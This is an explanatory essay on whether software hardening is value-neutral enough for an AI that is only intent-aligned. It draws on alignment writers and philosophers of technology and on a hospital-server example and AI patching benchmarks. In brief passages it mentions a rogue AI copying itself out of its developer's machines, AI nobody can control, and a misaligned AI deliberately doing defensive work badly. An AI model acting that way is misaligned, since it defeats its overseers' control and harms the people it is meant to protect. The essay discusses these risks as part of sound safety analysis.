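# The value-neutrality of computer security work as a reason it needs only minimal AI alignment

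## The argument and the ideas behind it

Computer security is the work of protecting computers and the information on them from people who want to misuse them. Some writers on AI safety want powerful AI systems to do much of this work early, before more dangerous systems are built. They choose this work partly because they think fixing a security flaw in a program raises few of the moral and political questions that divide people. On this view, an AI can do it without good moral judgment of its own, as long as it is trying to do what the people in charge of it want.

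No single author seems to have set out the whole argument. Its parts come from people who were mostly writing about other things, and the numbered form is a reconstruction:

1. Early powerful AI should first do jobs that reduce danger.
2. Hardening software (changing programs or their settings so that fewer attacks on them can succeed) is such a job.
3. Hardening involves few contested value judgments.
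4. Only contested value judgments call for value alignment, that is, for an AI that itself holds and acts on good or widely endorsed values.
5. So for hardening, intent alignment suffices: the AI need only be trying to do what its operator wants.

The conclusion concerns minimal alignment, the least alignment that suffices for trusting an AI with a given job. It leaves open how much alignment other jobs need. The reasoning also has a gap, because steps 3 and 4 show at most that a hardening AI can do without value alignment. Step 5 follows only if intent alignment leaves nothing else missing, such as competence or a habit of keeping to the systems and actions the operator has authorised (the AI's scope). The few contested judgments allowed for in step 3 may also be enough to cause trouble if they affect important decisions.

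The steps are easier to test with a hypothetical hospital that keeps its patients' records on one server. Doctors and nurses read and write the records, billing clerks read parts of them, and patients look up their own results through a website. The management has assigned an AI to secure the server. The head of the IT department, who gives the AI its daily instructions, is its operator, and the hospital is its principal, the body it acts for.

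### Intent and values

In 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined intent alignment by the AI's motive. An AI is aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. Christiano compares it to a human assistant who tries as hard as they can to be useful but may misread an instruction or fail to foresee a side effect. An assistant who buys apples because they think the boss likes them, when the boss prefers oranges, is still aligned. More knowledge would make the assistant better at the job but no more aligned.

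An intent-aligned AI can also make moral mistakes. Suppose the hospital's AI finds a serious flaw and takes the server offline for six hours to repair it, judging the delay to patients acceptable. The emergency ward needed the records that night, and most people would say the AI weighed the harms badly. It may still have been intent-aligned. Christiano adds that an aligned AI would also try to ask questions in the way its operator would like, weighing how much the decision matters and how sure it already is against the nuisance of an interruption. If the AI had guessed well enough when its operator would want to be asked, it would have phoned someone before taking the server offline.

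Value alignment differs from intent alignment when the operator wants something bad. If the IT head orders the AI to give an insurance company secret access to the records, an intent-aligned AI might check that he means it, warn him about the law, and then comply. A value-aligned AI would have its own reasons to refuse.

The contrast makes step 4 less obvious. An intent-aligned AI can do contested work too, by finding out what its operator thinks and acting on that, while the operator remains morally responsible. A neutral task only reduces how often the operator's opinion, or the AI's guess about it, settles something for people who do not share it. Critics of Christiano's definition also object that it moves some urgent problems from "alignment" to "competence", including helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation. Someone who accepts that objection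 will want to know which of these problems can arise even in routine work such as patching a server.

### Why a limited task might need less

The hope that an AI with a narrow job needs less alignment owes much to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, and to the pages he wrote in the 2010s for the explanatory website Arbital. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes an artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with roughly the breadth of human ability) that follows a series of human orders, each of which can be completed with a limited amount of effort. Its opposite is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a sovereign, an AI that pursues long-term goals in the world on its own.

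Yudkowsky gives several reasons why the task-bound system might be easier to make safe. It can ask its users questions before and during the job, and it needs only as much power as the job requires. The job is also easier to describe. Telling an AI what counts as curing cancer without killing patients or doing other damage is hard, but it may be easier than giving the AI a complete account of what people value. He says the gain might only take the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". He also warns that the users of an obedient tool will face temptation for as long as they have it.

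Under a related rule, the principle of minimality, the first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan that would stop the AGIs built soon after it from destroying the world. A plan's danger depends more on the thinking it requires of the AI than on how risky its physical steps look. Software hardening looks low-risk from the outside, since the AI only rewrites code and changes settings. The thinking involved is more worrying, because to find flaws the AI has to search for ways to break into systems, as an attacker does. In *Limited AGI*, Yudkowsky cautions that restricting an AI's abilities is harder than it sounds, partly because greater power is useful for almost any goal and designers would have to suppress the drive towards it everywhere it appears.

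Even a dull task requires an AI to meet many conditions. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, which Yudkowsky wrote in 2016, gives the example of ordering an AI to paint every car on Earth pink. The AI has to aim for pink cars rather than, say, pink pixels in its camera. It must not paint everything in sight just in case some of it is a car. It must not run people over, or use poisonous paint because it is cheaper. It has to stop safely when told to, which includes switching off any machines it has built, and it has to ask before it acquires new resources. The AI has to act somehow on the value that people should not be run over, even though nobody disputes that value. An intent-aligned AI can do so indirectly, because its operator does not want anyone run over.

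This is difficult because many ordinary words cannot be applied without knowing what people care about. Yudkowsky discusses such words in *Value-laden*. If a cancer drug raises a patient's thyroid-stimulating hormone by 5%, that is probably unimportant, but a 5% rise in serotonin that noticeably changes the patient's mood matters a good deal. Knowing the chemistry is not enough to tell which change matters. His remedy is to avoid the value-laden category by telling the AI to minimize all side effects and check the remaining ones with the operator. "Any effect" covers more than "bad effect" but has a simpler boundary, so an AI may learn it more reliably. For the hospital server, the equivalent order would be to patch one program, disturb as little else as possible, and report any service that behaves differently afterwards.

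Christiano was not persuaded that explicit, limited orders make an AI much safer. In the discussion on Arbital, he compared a system that follows such orders with one that predicts what its users would order and acts on the prediction. He argued that the predicting system would make mistakes, but ordinary ones, and that it would not need a subtle grasp of human values to predict that users would not order their own deaths. He also argued that a system that needs a person for every medium-term decision soon becomes impractical. Yudkowsky replied that the sovereign is probably much harder to build. Some critics suspect the reverse, because "what this agent wants" may be a more natural concept for an AI to learn than a physical chore.

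Yudkowsky also allowed for a possibility that would weaken the argument from neutrality. Nearly all the difficulty might lie in getting an AI to do anything one specifies at all, with only a little more needed to go from limited tasks to the whole of human value. In that case, choosing a neutral task would save hardly any work, because step 5 still requires intent alignment, which would be the hard part.

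### AI labour for defence

The proposal to put early AI to work on defence, which supplies steps 1 and 2, has more recent advocates. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his 2025 essay *AI for AI safety*, starts from the fact that better AI speeds up work on still better AI. Safe AI can also speed up work on safety, and he wants this second feedback loop either to outpace the growth of capabilities or to restrain it. He includes computer security among several ways to make the world harder to attack. AI labour could make it much harder for a rogue AI to copy itself out of its developer's machines or to seize other people's computers. He mentions in particular formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets a stated specification. If AI could prove enough code secure, the general level of security might change radically.

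Carlsmith places this work in what he calls a sweet spot, a period in which AI systems are capable enough to greatly improve safety but cannot yet disempower humanity, given the precautions against them. He is unsure whether such a period will come, or whether it will last. His first choice of task for these systems is alignment research, not security. He also describes an opposing group, including the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who think AI labour will stay unhelpful or unsafe until humans have made radical progress on alignment themselves. If they are right, step 1 is bad advice about early AI, however neutral the task is.

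Ajeya Cotra, a researcher and grantmaker on AI risk, comes closest to naming computer security work specifically, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on global problems. She expects powerful AI to expose many flaws in weapons systems, power grids and other critical machinery, and proposes that defenders use the same AI to find and patch them before attackers exploit them. Her plan needs perhaps six months or a year between the arrival of AI that is useful for this work and the arrival of AI that nobody can control. It could also fail if the first AIs to matter are good at AI research and little else.

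Cotra's reason for expecting programming skills early does not depend on neutrality. Developers can train an AI on whether its code ran, a signal that is quick and hard to fake, but they have no such signal for moral philosophy or policy design. Software security therefore looks like a sensible early job even to someone who thinks it is full of contested values. Cotra stops well short of step 5. Her plan starts from uncertainty about whether the AIs are aligned, and she warns that a misaligned AI would have reason to do defensive work badly.

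People outside the alignment debate have also reached step 2, but they argue from the balance between attack and defence rather than from the moral simplicity of the work. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, argues that AI's skill at finding flaws helps defenders more than attackers, because a defender who finds a flaw can patch it and permanently stop attackers from using it. This advantage depends on AI also being able to write sound patches. IFP, an American policy think tank, wants the federal government to get defenders early access to the best models and to pay for using them to repair open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse.

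### Agreeing on the attacker

The nearest thing to a source for step 3, the claim that hardening involves few contested judgments, is *My techno-optimism* (2023), an essay by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. He argues for speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack, a programme he calls "d/acc", partly because he distrusts plans that give great power to a few people. He sorts digital technology by asking, "how hard is it to agree, in principle, who the attacker is?"

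Buterin uses "cyber defence" for cases where reasonable people easily agree on who is in the wrong, such as when someone tries to break into your cryptocurrency wallet or floods a website with traffic to knock it offline. He uses "info defence" for cases where agreement is hard, and the standard example is misinformation. People disagree about whether a given claim is a false rumour or a suppressed truth, so a tool that deletes falsehoods will favour one side. Buterin prefers tools that avoid this problem, such as Community Notes on Twitter, which adds a correction to a post only when users from across the political spectrum approve of it.

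Buterin does not say how well aligned a cyber-defending AI must be. The inference that it needs only minimal alignment comes from the reconstruction, and it relies heavily on his distinction. People can agree about who the attacker is and still disagree about what to do or who should bear the burden. Buterin himself gives counterexamples. Almost everyone dislikes spam, yet the measures against it have made it very hard to run an independent email service and have left a few large providers in control of email. Websites that block visitors who use privacy tools may keep out attackers, but they also keep out innocent people.

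### Security terms and the hospital server

Butler Lampson's *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security* (1990) divides what people want from security into four categories, and the hospital needs all of them. Secrecy is control over who can read information, so a patient's neighbour should not be able to look up the diagnosis. Integrity is control over how information changes, so that nobody can improperly alter a blood type or a dose. Availability is prompt access, which matters most when an ambulance arrives. Accountability means knowing who has had access to what, so that the hospital can find out who opened a well-known patient's file if it turns up in a newspaper.

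Nobody can fully achieve all of this against every attacker. Very strong protection costs too much and gets in the way of ordinary work, for example by making a nurse type a long password between patients. The hospital therefore needs a threat model, a statement of what it is protecting, for whom, and against which attackers. Its threat model might cover criminals who lock up records for ransom and employees who snoop, but leave out foreign intelligence services because they would cost too much to resist. Lampson recommends comparing the cost of each safeguard with the loss it is expected to prevent, but admits that no one can calculate this very precisely.

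A security policy is the set of rules about what the system allows. One rule at the hospital might be that nurses may read the records of patients on their own ward. A security mechanism is whatever enforces the rules, such as the login system and the code that checks each request. Security texts often call the users and programs that make such requests "principals". This report uses "subjects" instead, because in AI alignment a principal is the person or body an AI acts for.

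In many flaws, the mechanism fails to carry out the policy. Suppose a patient who changes one digit in a web address can read a stranger's test results. The hospital's rules don't permit this, so an AI that repairs the code enforces a rule that people have already made. Such repairs are the best evidence for step 3. But people had to choose that rule, and Lampson insists that each user must decide what security means for them. A defence agency, he says, will tend to care most about secrecy, while a commercial firm cares more about the integrity of its assets. He concludes that there is no absolute notion of a secure system, just as no action is legal or illegal apart from the laws of some country. If he is right, the repair at the hospital is uncontroversial only as long as the hospital's rule about who may read test results is uncontroversial too.

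## What "value-neutral" can mean for a technology

Step 3 of the argument is that hardening involves few contested value judgments or, in shorthand, that it is "value-neutral". A task can be value-neutral in at least three senses. It is neutral in agreement when nearly everyone it affects would accept its goal. It is neutral in specification when people can define success and check for it without using moral terms. It is neutral in effect when completing it does not shift power or benefit from some people to others.

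A door lock shows that one of these claims can be true when another is false. A manufacturer can require that the lock open with its own key, stay shut for every other key, and resist someone with a set of picks for ten minutes. A tester can check all of this without any opinion about property, so the job of making the lock is neutral in specification. It is not neutral in effect, because a lock gives whoever holds the key control over a room and takes that control from everyone else. If a landlord changes the lock while a tenant is out, the new lock passes the same tests as the old one, but the tenant has nowhere to sleep. Whether people agree on a lock's purpose depends on which door it secures. Nearly everyone in a block of flats wants the street door to keep burglars out, but the tenant never agreed to the landlord's new lock.

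People can also agree on what a task should achieve without being able to specify it. Everyone at a hospital may want staff to treat patients with dignity, yet nobody can write a test for dignity that leaves out moral terms.

The repair that stops the hospital's patients from reading strangers' test results does well on two of the three senses of neutrality. Almost everyone wants it, and a tester can confirm it by typing in the address of someone else's results and getting an error. It isn't strictly neutral in effect, since people who could read strangers' results no longer can. Nearly all security work has such effects, because its purpose is to let some people do things and stop others. Leaving out the losses of snoopers and burglars because they had no right to what they lost would be a moral judgment, even if an easy one. Step 3 is therefore most plausible as a claim about agreement.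 Critics who call security political are mostly talking about its effects, and they can be right about those without refuting step 3.

### Winner's two kinds of political technology

*Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, by the political theorist Langdon Winner (1986), contains the best-known argument that technologies can be political in themselves. Winner uses "politics" to mean arrangements of power and authority among people, and what people do within them. He thinks a technology can be political in two ways.

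One way a technology can be political, according to Winner, is that its design settles a dispute in a community. His famous example is the work of Robert Moses, who built roads, parks and bridges around New York from the 1920s to the 1970s. About two hundred overpasses cross the parkways on Long Island, and some have only nine feet of clearance at the kerb, too low for the twelve-foot buses of the time. Relying on Moses's biographer Robert Caro, Winner says Moses wanted to keep poor and Black New Yorkers, who mostly travelled by public transport, away from the park at Jones Beach.

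Winner's more useful example for computer security, the mechanical tomato harvester, involves no bad intentions. Researchers at the University of California developed the machine, which harvests a row of tomatoes in a single pass. It cut costs by about five to seven dollars a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s the industry had lost an estimated 32,000 jobs. Two scholars who studied the controversy concluded that the inventors did not want to concentrate the industry. The engineers met a clear specification, and the benefits went mainly to large farms.

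Winner adds that political disputes often continue after the decision to adopt a technology. After an organisation decides to install computers, people can still fight over the programs, the components and who gets access to what. Such choices are easiest to make when a system is new. Once people have invested money in the first design and become used to it, the freedom to choose disappears in practice.

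The other way is that a technology requires a certain social order, or at least fits one much better than the alternatives. Winner's clearest case is the atom bomb, which is so dangerous that any state that has one needs a strict chain of command to control it. A weaker claim of this type is that solar power suits local democracy because communities can run small installations themselves. Winner doubts this and thinks the result will depend on how people arrange the equipment and the institutions around it.

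Winner also discusses plutonium, which is a closer parallel to computer security. If power stations ran on it, thieves or terrorists might steal some, and governments would then have a persuasive case for vetting workers, tapping phones and perhaps searching whole districts. The danger of theft creates pressure to control people who have stolen nothing. The hospital's server could create similar pressure on a small scale, because records kept in one place are worth stealing, which gives the management a reason to watch its staff. Most security software is much more flexible than a bomb, though, so Winner's first route applies to it more often, and its effects depend on who chooses the design.

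Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026), in *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?*, argue that philosophers who followed Winner have focused too much on single objects and their immediate effects. If they are right, someone reviewing an AI's security work patch by patch could find nothing objectionable and still miss a change in the wider system, such as every hospital in a region coming to depend on one company for repairs.

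### Code, browsers and cryptography

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig applied a related idea to computing by describing code as a form of regulation. A law against copying a film threatens the copier with a penalty, while a player with no copy function doesn't let the viewer copy the film at all. *Governing the Algorithmic City*, by the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024), opens with a 2006 passage in which Lessig predicted that the power to regulate would move into a new kind of structure, and urged people to ask whether anyone was exercising it properly. Lazar is more cautious about how new this power is, but agrees that the means of governing have changed. He counts security services such as Cloudflare and CrowdStrike among the systems that now stand between people and shape how they deal with one another.

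Nissenbaum, Friedman and Felten (2001), in *Computer Security*, apply Winner's idea to web browsers. They accept that a computer system can settle moral and political controversies, and add that seeing which values it favours may require studying its inner workings. They recommend value-sensitive design, in which designers treat human values as constraints on a good design. As part of the project, they interviewed 72 people in three parts of the United States about what they feared and valued online. To illustrate the method, they imagine a browser that automatically downloads small programs from any website. A reviewer might conclude that the design gives too little weight to the risk of harm, and recommend that the browser refuse such programs or accept them only under strict conditions.

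Nissenbaum and colleagues accept the usual technical goals of security, which are confidentiality (Lampson's secrecy), integrity and availability. They call these goals "indeterminate (not wrong)" on moral questions, because the goals alone don't determine how a designer should trade one against another. They compare two ways of making an unsafe neighbourhood safer. Residents can make themselves less vulnerable by fitting metal doors and stronger locks, or they can weaken the threat with round-the-clock surveillance and searches of anyone who looks suspicious. Both may reduce burglary, but measures against the threat usually intrude more on other people, while reducing vulnerability can cost more.

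Hardening a computer system is like installing a metal door, in that it mainly changes the defender's own property. This is a good reason to expect less disagreement about hardening than about other security work. Its effects are still not neutral, because someone decides who gets access.

In *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work*, the cryptographer Phillip Rogaway (2015) says that cryptography, the mathematics of keeping messages secret and proving who sent them, "rearranges power: it configures who can do what, from what". He was addressing fellow cryptographers two years after Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance, and complained that most of them saw their field as a politically neutral game. He uses "implicit politics" for what scientists do when their technical work changes power relations as a by-product, whether or not they are politically active.

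His examples show that whom encryption helps depends heavily on the system around the mathematics. Ordinary encryption lets a person with a cheap computer keep a secret from a government. The same encryption can serve a film company that sends a customer an encrypted film and hides the key in a device she cannot open, or the police, if the law gives them a copy of every key. Rogaway still thinks ordinary encryption tends to favour ordinary people, because it is cheap and easy to share, and making it favour the powerful takes work. Leah Rosenbloom's *Cryptography and Collective Power* finds that in practice cryptography has both helped and hindered grassroots political groups.

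Rogaway also describes identity-based encryption, which lets people send a secret message using only the recipient's email address. This works because a central authority issues everyone's secret keys, which also lets it read everyone's messages. Engineers can split that power among several bodies, but the basic design still tends towards central control.

Differential privacy is a harder case. It mathematically guarantees that removing any one person's data from a database would not make any answer drawn from it much more or less likely. Rogaway objects that the definition treats the database's owner as the good party and the people who query it as the adversary, when the owner, or someone who steals the data from the owner, is often the main threat. Ilya Mironov, an expert on the method, replied to him that the definition does not specify who the adversary is. A company can treat its own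 analysts as adversaries, and in one version everyone keeps their own data. Rogaway accepted the explanation but expected that efficiency, habit and the authorities' desire to hold data would almost always lead to a central database.

Both may be right, since Mironov was describing what the mathematics permits and Rogaway was predicting what institutions would do with it. Either way, an engineer can prove that a system meets the definition without asking whether that definition specifies the right adversary, and Buterin's question about who the attacker is then gets settled without debate.

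### The defence of neutrality

Philosophers seldom defend the neutrality of technology outright. Heyndels (2023) names Joseph Pitt as a clear exception. Pitt's *Guns Don't Kill, People Kill* (2014) takes its title from the American gun lobby's slogan and argues that values belong to the people who design and use things, not to the things themselves. *On Guns and other Devices* contrasts the slogan with the opposite view, that a society where guns circulate freely differs from one that strictly controls them.

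As Heyndels describes it, critics often argue that a technology is not neutral because its designer had certain moral values or bad purposes in mind. Pitt's side has a good answer, which is that those values and purposes belong to the designer, not the technology. A knife made for a murder cuts bread as well as any other. If Moses did mean to exclude Black families from the beach, the prejudice was his and not a property of the low overpasses.

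Defenders of value-neutrality can also point to technologies that people use for opposing ends. Luke Fernandez teaches Winner's essay alongside an article in which Taylor Boas examines how China and Saudi Arabia control the internet and concludes that it "has no inherent political logic". Rogaway himself quotes Schneier's remark that encryption is only mathematics and that "math has no agency".

Doubts about the Long Island bridges have helped this side too. Pitt cites a 1999 article by Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper whose title lists the bridges among "urban legends". Bunk's *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)* recounts that Caro got the story from Sidney Shapiro, a close associate of Moses who had been chief engineer of the commission that ran the parks. Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News*, which summarises a journalist's fact check, notes that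 there is no second source and no written order. It also reports that, in the German sociologist Bernward Joerges's view, all parkways of the period had low bridges, although Joerges called Moses a "structural racist" too.

NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* reports that Thomas Campanella, a professor at Cornell, measured the eastbound bridges on the Southern State Parkway and found that they averaged 107.6 inches, just under nine feet, and were substantially lower than those on earlier parkways. He also pointed out that all the early American parkways excluded both buses and trucks to preserve the parkways' appearance. An article in City Journal replies that low bridges do not prove a racist motive, and cites a bus company's 1937 timetable showing daily service to Jones Beach.

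Moses's motive remains uncertain. If the rules already kept buses off the parkway, the low bridges made little difference when they were new. They would have mattered later if anyone had tried to lift the ban, because repealing a rule is far easier than raising two hundred bridges. Winner's general claim doesn't depend on this example, since the tomato harvester changed who could make a living from tomatoes without anyone intending it.

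The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Pitt's argument is about where to look for motives and whom to hold responsible. Winner's examples show that a design can keep helping some people and excluding others whatever its later users want. A twelve-foot bus, for example, will not fit under a nine-foot bridge, whatever the driver intends. Winner also says that the social effects of a flexible technology depend on the people who can influence its design, which Pitt could accept. The defence of neutrality does not show that security software is neutral in its effects.

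Agreement about a technology can also change while the technology stays the same. *Searching for European Alternatives* (Sarkar, 2026) examines 22 decisions by European public bodies to move away from the market-leading software. In 2011 a group of Copenhagen hospitals announced a switch to LibreOffice, a free office package, because of cost and poor customer support. When Denmark's Ministry of Digital Affairs turned to the same package in 2025, it cited digital sovereignty, meaning a state's control over the technology it depends on. An AI could have treated the choice of supplier as routine in 2011, but by 2025 the same choice might have needed a minister's approval.

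### Who makes the choice

According to step 4 of the argument, only contested value judgments call for value alignment. The objection from politics is that security work involves many such judgments, because it determines who holds power. This objection is not enough by itself to defeat the argument.

A task can have thoroughly political effects and still require no moral judgment from the worker, provided someone else has made the choice. Suppose the residents of a building vote on who may have a key to a shared storeroom, and a locksmith fits the lock. The work takes power from the people without keys, and the vote may have been bitter, but the locksmith has no moral question to answer because the residents have already settled it. The hospital's AI is in the same position if management decides that billing clerks may no longer read psychiatric notes. The clerks may object, but the AI only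 has to understand the decision and carry it out faithfully.

The objection therefore succeeds when the AI has to make the choice itself, or when it should not obey the person who made the choice.

An AI can end up making the choice because its orders are vague. If the IT head tells it to "tighten access to the records", it has to decide whether a night nurse may open the file of a patient on another ward. For *Practical Cybersecurity Ethics*, Flechais and Chalhoub (2023) interviewed fifteen security experts and found that the profession expects all its members to make such decisions, which mix technical facts with subjective views. They also warn of the "technocratic fallacy", the belief that because a risk is technical, only technical people can decide what to do about it. An operator who leaves such decisions to an AI makes much the same mistake.

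The AI could ask about a hidden value choice if it notices one. To notice, it has to know what people care about, but it doesn't have to care about those things itself. Handling these choices therefore requires more competence before it requires better values. The argument is much weaker when nobody is available to ask, or when questions come up faster than anyone can think about them. The AI can then only guess what its operator would say, and the operator may not have a view. A review afterwards may come too late for the reason Winner gives, because by then the staff have arranged their work around the AI's choice.

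The operator may also be the wrong person to ask. Usman, Zou and Zappala (2025), in *Human-Centered Threat Modeling in Practice*, contrast ordinary threat modelling, which treats security engineers as the experts, with a newer approach that treats the people at risk as the experts on the dangers they face. The IT head's threat model might cover ransomware gangs but omit the danger to a nurse whose violent former husband works in the billing office, and that would be a choice about her safety made without hearing from her.

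Whether an AI should carry out a choice depends partly on who made it and how. Lazar thinks that power exercised through software can be proper when it serves justified ends, follows legitimate procedures and is held by people with the authority to use it. The residents' vote on the storeroom probably meets those conditions, unlike a landlord's decision to lock out a tenant without going to court. Rogaway would hold the locksmith partly responsible too. He recalls that the Nuremberg trials did not accept following orders as an excuse, and he wants engineers to judge what their work is for. By that standard, intent alignment would not be enough for an AI whose principal might give a seriously wrong order, even if the task were as simple as changing a lock. Other people can make part of that judgment. A locksmith who asks to see a court order before changing an occupied flat's lock doesn't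 need to judge the eviction, and a hospital could similarly require a second official's approval before its AI changes who can read the records.

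## Finding and fixing software flaws

Many security flaws are ordinary programming mistakes, and repairing them fits step 3 of the argument better than any other security work does. Few users want a program's mistakes kept, and engineers can usually describe a correct repair without using moral terms. A small flaw on the hospital's server illustrates the extent to which this is true.

### A 64-byte buffer

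When a doctor looks up a patient, her computer sends the server a request containing the patient's name. The server copies the request into a buffer, a fixed stretch of memory with room for 64 bytes, or 64 letters of plain English text. The server's program, written in C, never checks how long the request is. If a request is 80 bytes long, the last 16 bytes overwrite whatever the server keeps next to the buffer. That may be unused space, another patient's details, or the address of the next instruction the server will run. An attacker who can overwrite that address may be able to take over the server.

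Programmers number the positions in the buffer from 0 to 63. If i is the position of a byte that the server writes, the copying is safe when every write satisfies

0 ≤ i < 64.

A request of n bytes fills positions 0 to n − 1, so the condition holds for requests of up to 64 bytes and fails for longer ones. Two people who disagreed completely about medical ethics would get the same answer if they checked this.

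To find the flaw, the AI can read the code and notice that it never compares n with 64. It can also run a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs to see whether any of them makes it misbehave. An overflow often does no visible damage, so testers add a sanitizer, extra code that halts the program as soon as it writes outside a buffer. To reproduce the flaw, the AI sends 65 letters to a copy of the server, and the sanitizer reports a write to position 64. So far the AI has only needed to know where the buffer ends, and anyone with the same copy of the server can repeat the test.

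The AI could stop the overflow by making the server reject requests longer than 64 bytes, keep only the first 64 bytes, or use a larger buffer, but these fixes affect patients differently. If the server cuts requests short, two long names that begin the same way may bring up the wrong record. If it rejects long requests, staff cannot find some patients at all. This affects some languages more than others, because in UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, a Russian letter takes two bytes and a Hindi character takes three, so 64 bytes hold 64 English letters but only 32 Russian ones or 21 Hindi ones. An engineer can require, for example, that every name in the hospital's register fit, but someone has to think of that requirement, because it doesn't follow from the condition on i.

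The AI then repeats the 65-letter request to confirm that the patch stops the overflow, and runs the hospital's existing tests to confirm that ordinary searches still return the right records. These tests cover only some of the possible requests, but the AI can prove that the condition 0 ≤ i < 64 holds for all of them. Suppose the patched server rejects any request with n > 64. Copying then starts only if n ≤ 64, and every write has 0 ≤ i < n, so 0 ≤ i < 64.

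The proof needs no moral terms, but the condition would also hold for a server that rejected every request. The AI therefore also needs a requirement about usefulness, for example that every request the server used to handle correctly still gets the same answer. "Correctly" isn't a moral word here, but its meaning depends on what the hospital wants the server to do.

### Patches that pass their tests

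AI systems have already attempted this whole sequence on real software. DARPA, the American defence department's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. For the final, the organisers planted 63 flaws in open-source programs, and seven teams' systems spent about 143 hours trying to find and repair them without human help. Each team had $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of credit for AI models, according to *SoK*, a detailed study of the competition (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026).

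DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. That is a discovery rate of 86%, compared with 37% at the semifinal a year earlier. DARPA describes the 68% patching rate as a share of the flaws the teams found, but it is a share of all 63. The teams patched about 80% of the flaws they found.

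DARPA also gives an average cost of about $152 per task. In DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, this is the cost of one success of any kind, which could be a patch, a proof that a flaw existed, or a correct judgment of a warning from another tool, so it is not the price of a patch. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they patched, though this overstates the cost of a single repair because seven teams were duplicating one another's work.

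The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 at the time, 6 in C programs and 12 in Java programs. CyberScoop reported that the systems patched 11 of the Java flaws and none of the C ones. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 such flaws, of which the systems had patched 12. These figures cover patches the systems produced, whether or not the programs' maintainers accepted them.

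Finding flaws may be getting easier faster than fixing them. The AI company Anthropic claims that its model Mythos found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser, according to a news report that a reader quoted in the comments on Schneier's April 2026 essay. The claim is only about finding flaws. Schneier is less confident about AI's ability to patch them, because patching often takes more testing and a better understanding of the whole system.

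The competition's results support his caution, because they show that a patch can pass every automatic test and still be wrong. *PatchIsland* (2026) notes that the organisers checked the submitted patches by hand after the competition ended. Zhang and colleagues also ran two simpler repair agents on the 63 planted flaws, using AI tools from 2025, and gave the agents the inputs that triggered each flaw. Experts reviewed the patches that passed all the automatic tests and judged that 20 of 53 from Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, were wrong, as were 26 of 57 from a minimal agent taken from the winning team's system. The two highest-placed teams did better in the competition itself, where roughly 16% and 21% of their patches were wrong.

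Some of the agents stopped an endless loop by capping its repetitions, without removing the cause. A patch to an image library prevented a crash but gave pixels along edges the wrong colours. Another patch protected users from malicious archive files but also altered links in harmless ones. Reviewers could explain what was wrong with each patch without moral terms, and better moral values would not have helped the agents avoid these mistakes.

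In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 213 flaws in C and C++ programs, choosing flaws whose cause lay away from the place where the program crashed. They also moved each flaw into altered code so that an agent could not reproduce a published fix from its training data. On an older set of flaws, about a quarter of the agents' patches had been very close to the developers' own. A patch counted as valid only if it stopped a whole family of related crashes, gave the same output as a reference repair on harmless inputs, and passed the project's own tests.

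The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the original crash in 97.2% of the tasks but produced a valid patch in only 59.2%. There were 67 tasks that none of the eleven agents solved. The hospital's buffer overflow should be easier to fix than these, because it occurs on the same line of code as its cause.

Shen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a flaw in mruby, a program that runs scripts in the language Ruby. One part of mruby translates a script into simpler instructions, and another part carries them out. When a command had many arguments, the first part should have packed them into a list, but because of a wrong number in the code, it sometimes didn't. The second part then tried to read a list that wasn't there and crashed. The developers corrected the translation. The AI agent added a check where the crash occurred, which stopped the crash but still allowed mruby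 to run the command with the wrong arguments without warning. On a hospital server, that could be worse than a crash, which staff would at least notice.

An intent-aligned AI could write such a patch by mistake while trying to do what its operator wants. Even if the task involves no contested values, roughly one in five of its repairs could be wrong. The figures are therefore stronger evidence against the jump to step 5 than against step 3.

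### Ruling out whole classes of mistake

A team can also switch to a memory-safe language, such as Rust, which prevents a program from using memory it isn't allowed to use. When a Rust program tries to write to position 64 of a 64-byte buffer, the program stops before the write happens. Rust enforces the condition 0 ≤ i < 64 even if nobody has thought about it, and it checks every other buffer in the program the same way. Rust's compiler, which translates the code for the machine, also rejects code that uses a piece of memory after releasing it, or releases it twice.

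Stopping the program protects the records, but it may take the server offline, so an attacker could send overlong requests to interrupt the hospital's work. Memory safety also doesn't prevent a patient from changing one digit in a web address and reading a stranger's test results. The server is allowed to read the memory that holds those results, and the mistake is in the rule that determines who can see them.

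Rewriting a large program used to cost too much for many teams to make such a switch. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes using AI to move Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, to Rust from Zig, a language that leaves memory management to the programmer. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to translate it by hand. He had about 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude working at a time, some translating the code and others looking for errors in the translation. They finished in 11 days for about $165,000, and the result passed all of Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks.

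Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so he has an interest in the story. He says Claude Code now runs on the Rust version of Bun. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) confirmed that part by looking inside his own copy of Claude Code, where he found the number of a Bun version that had not yet been released to the public.

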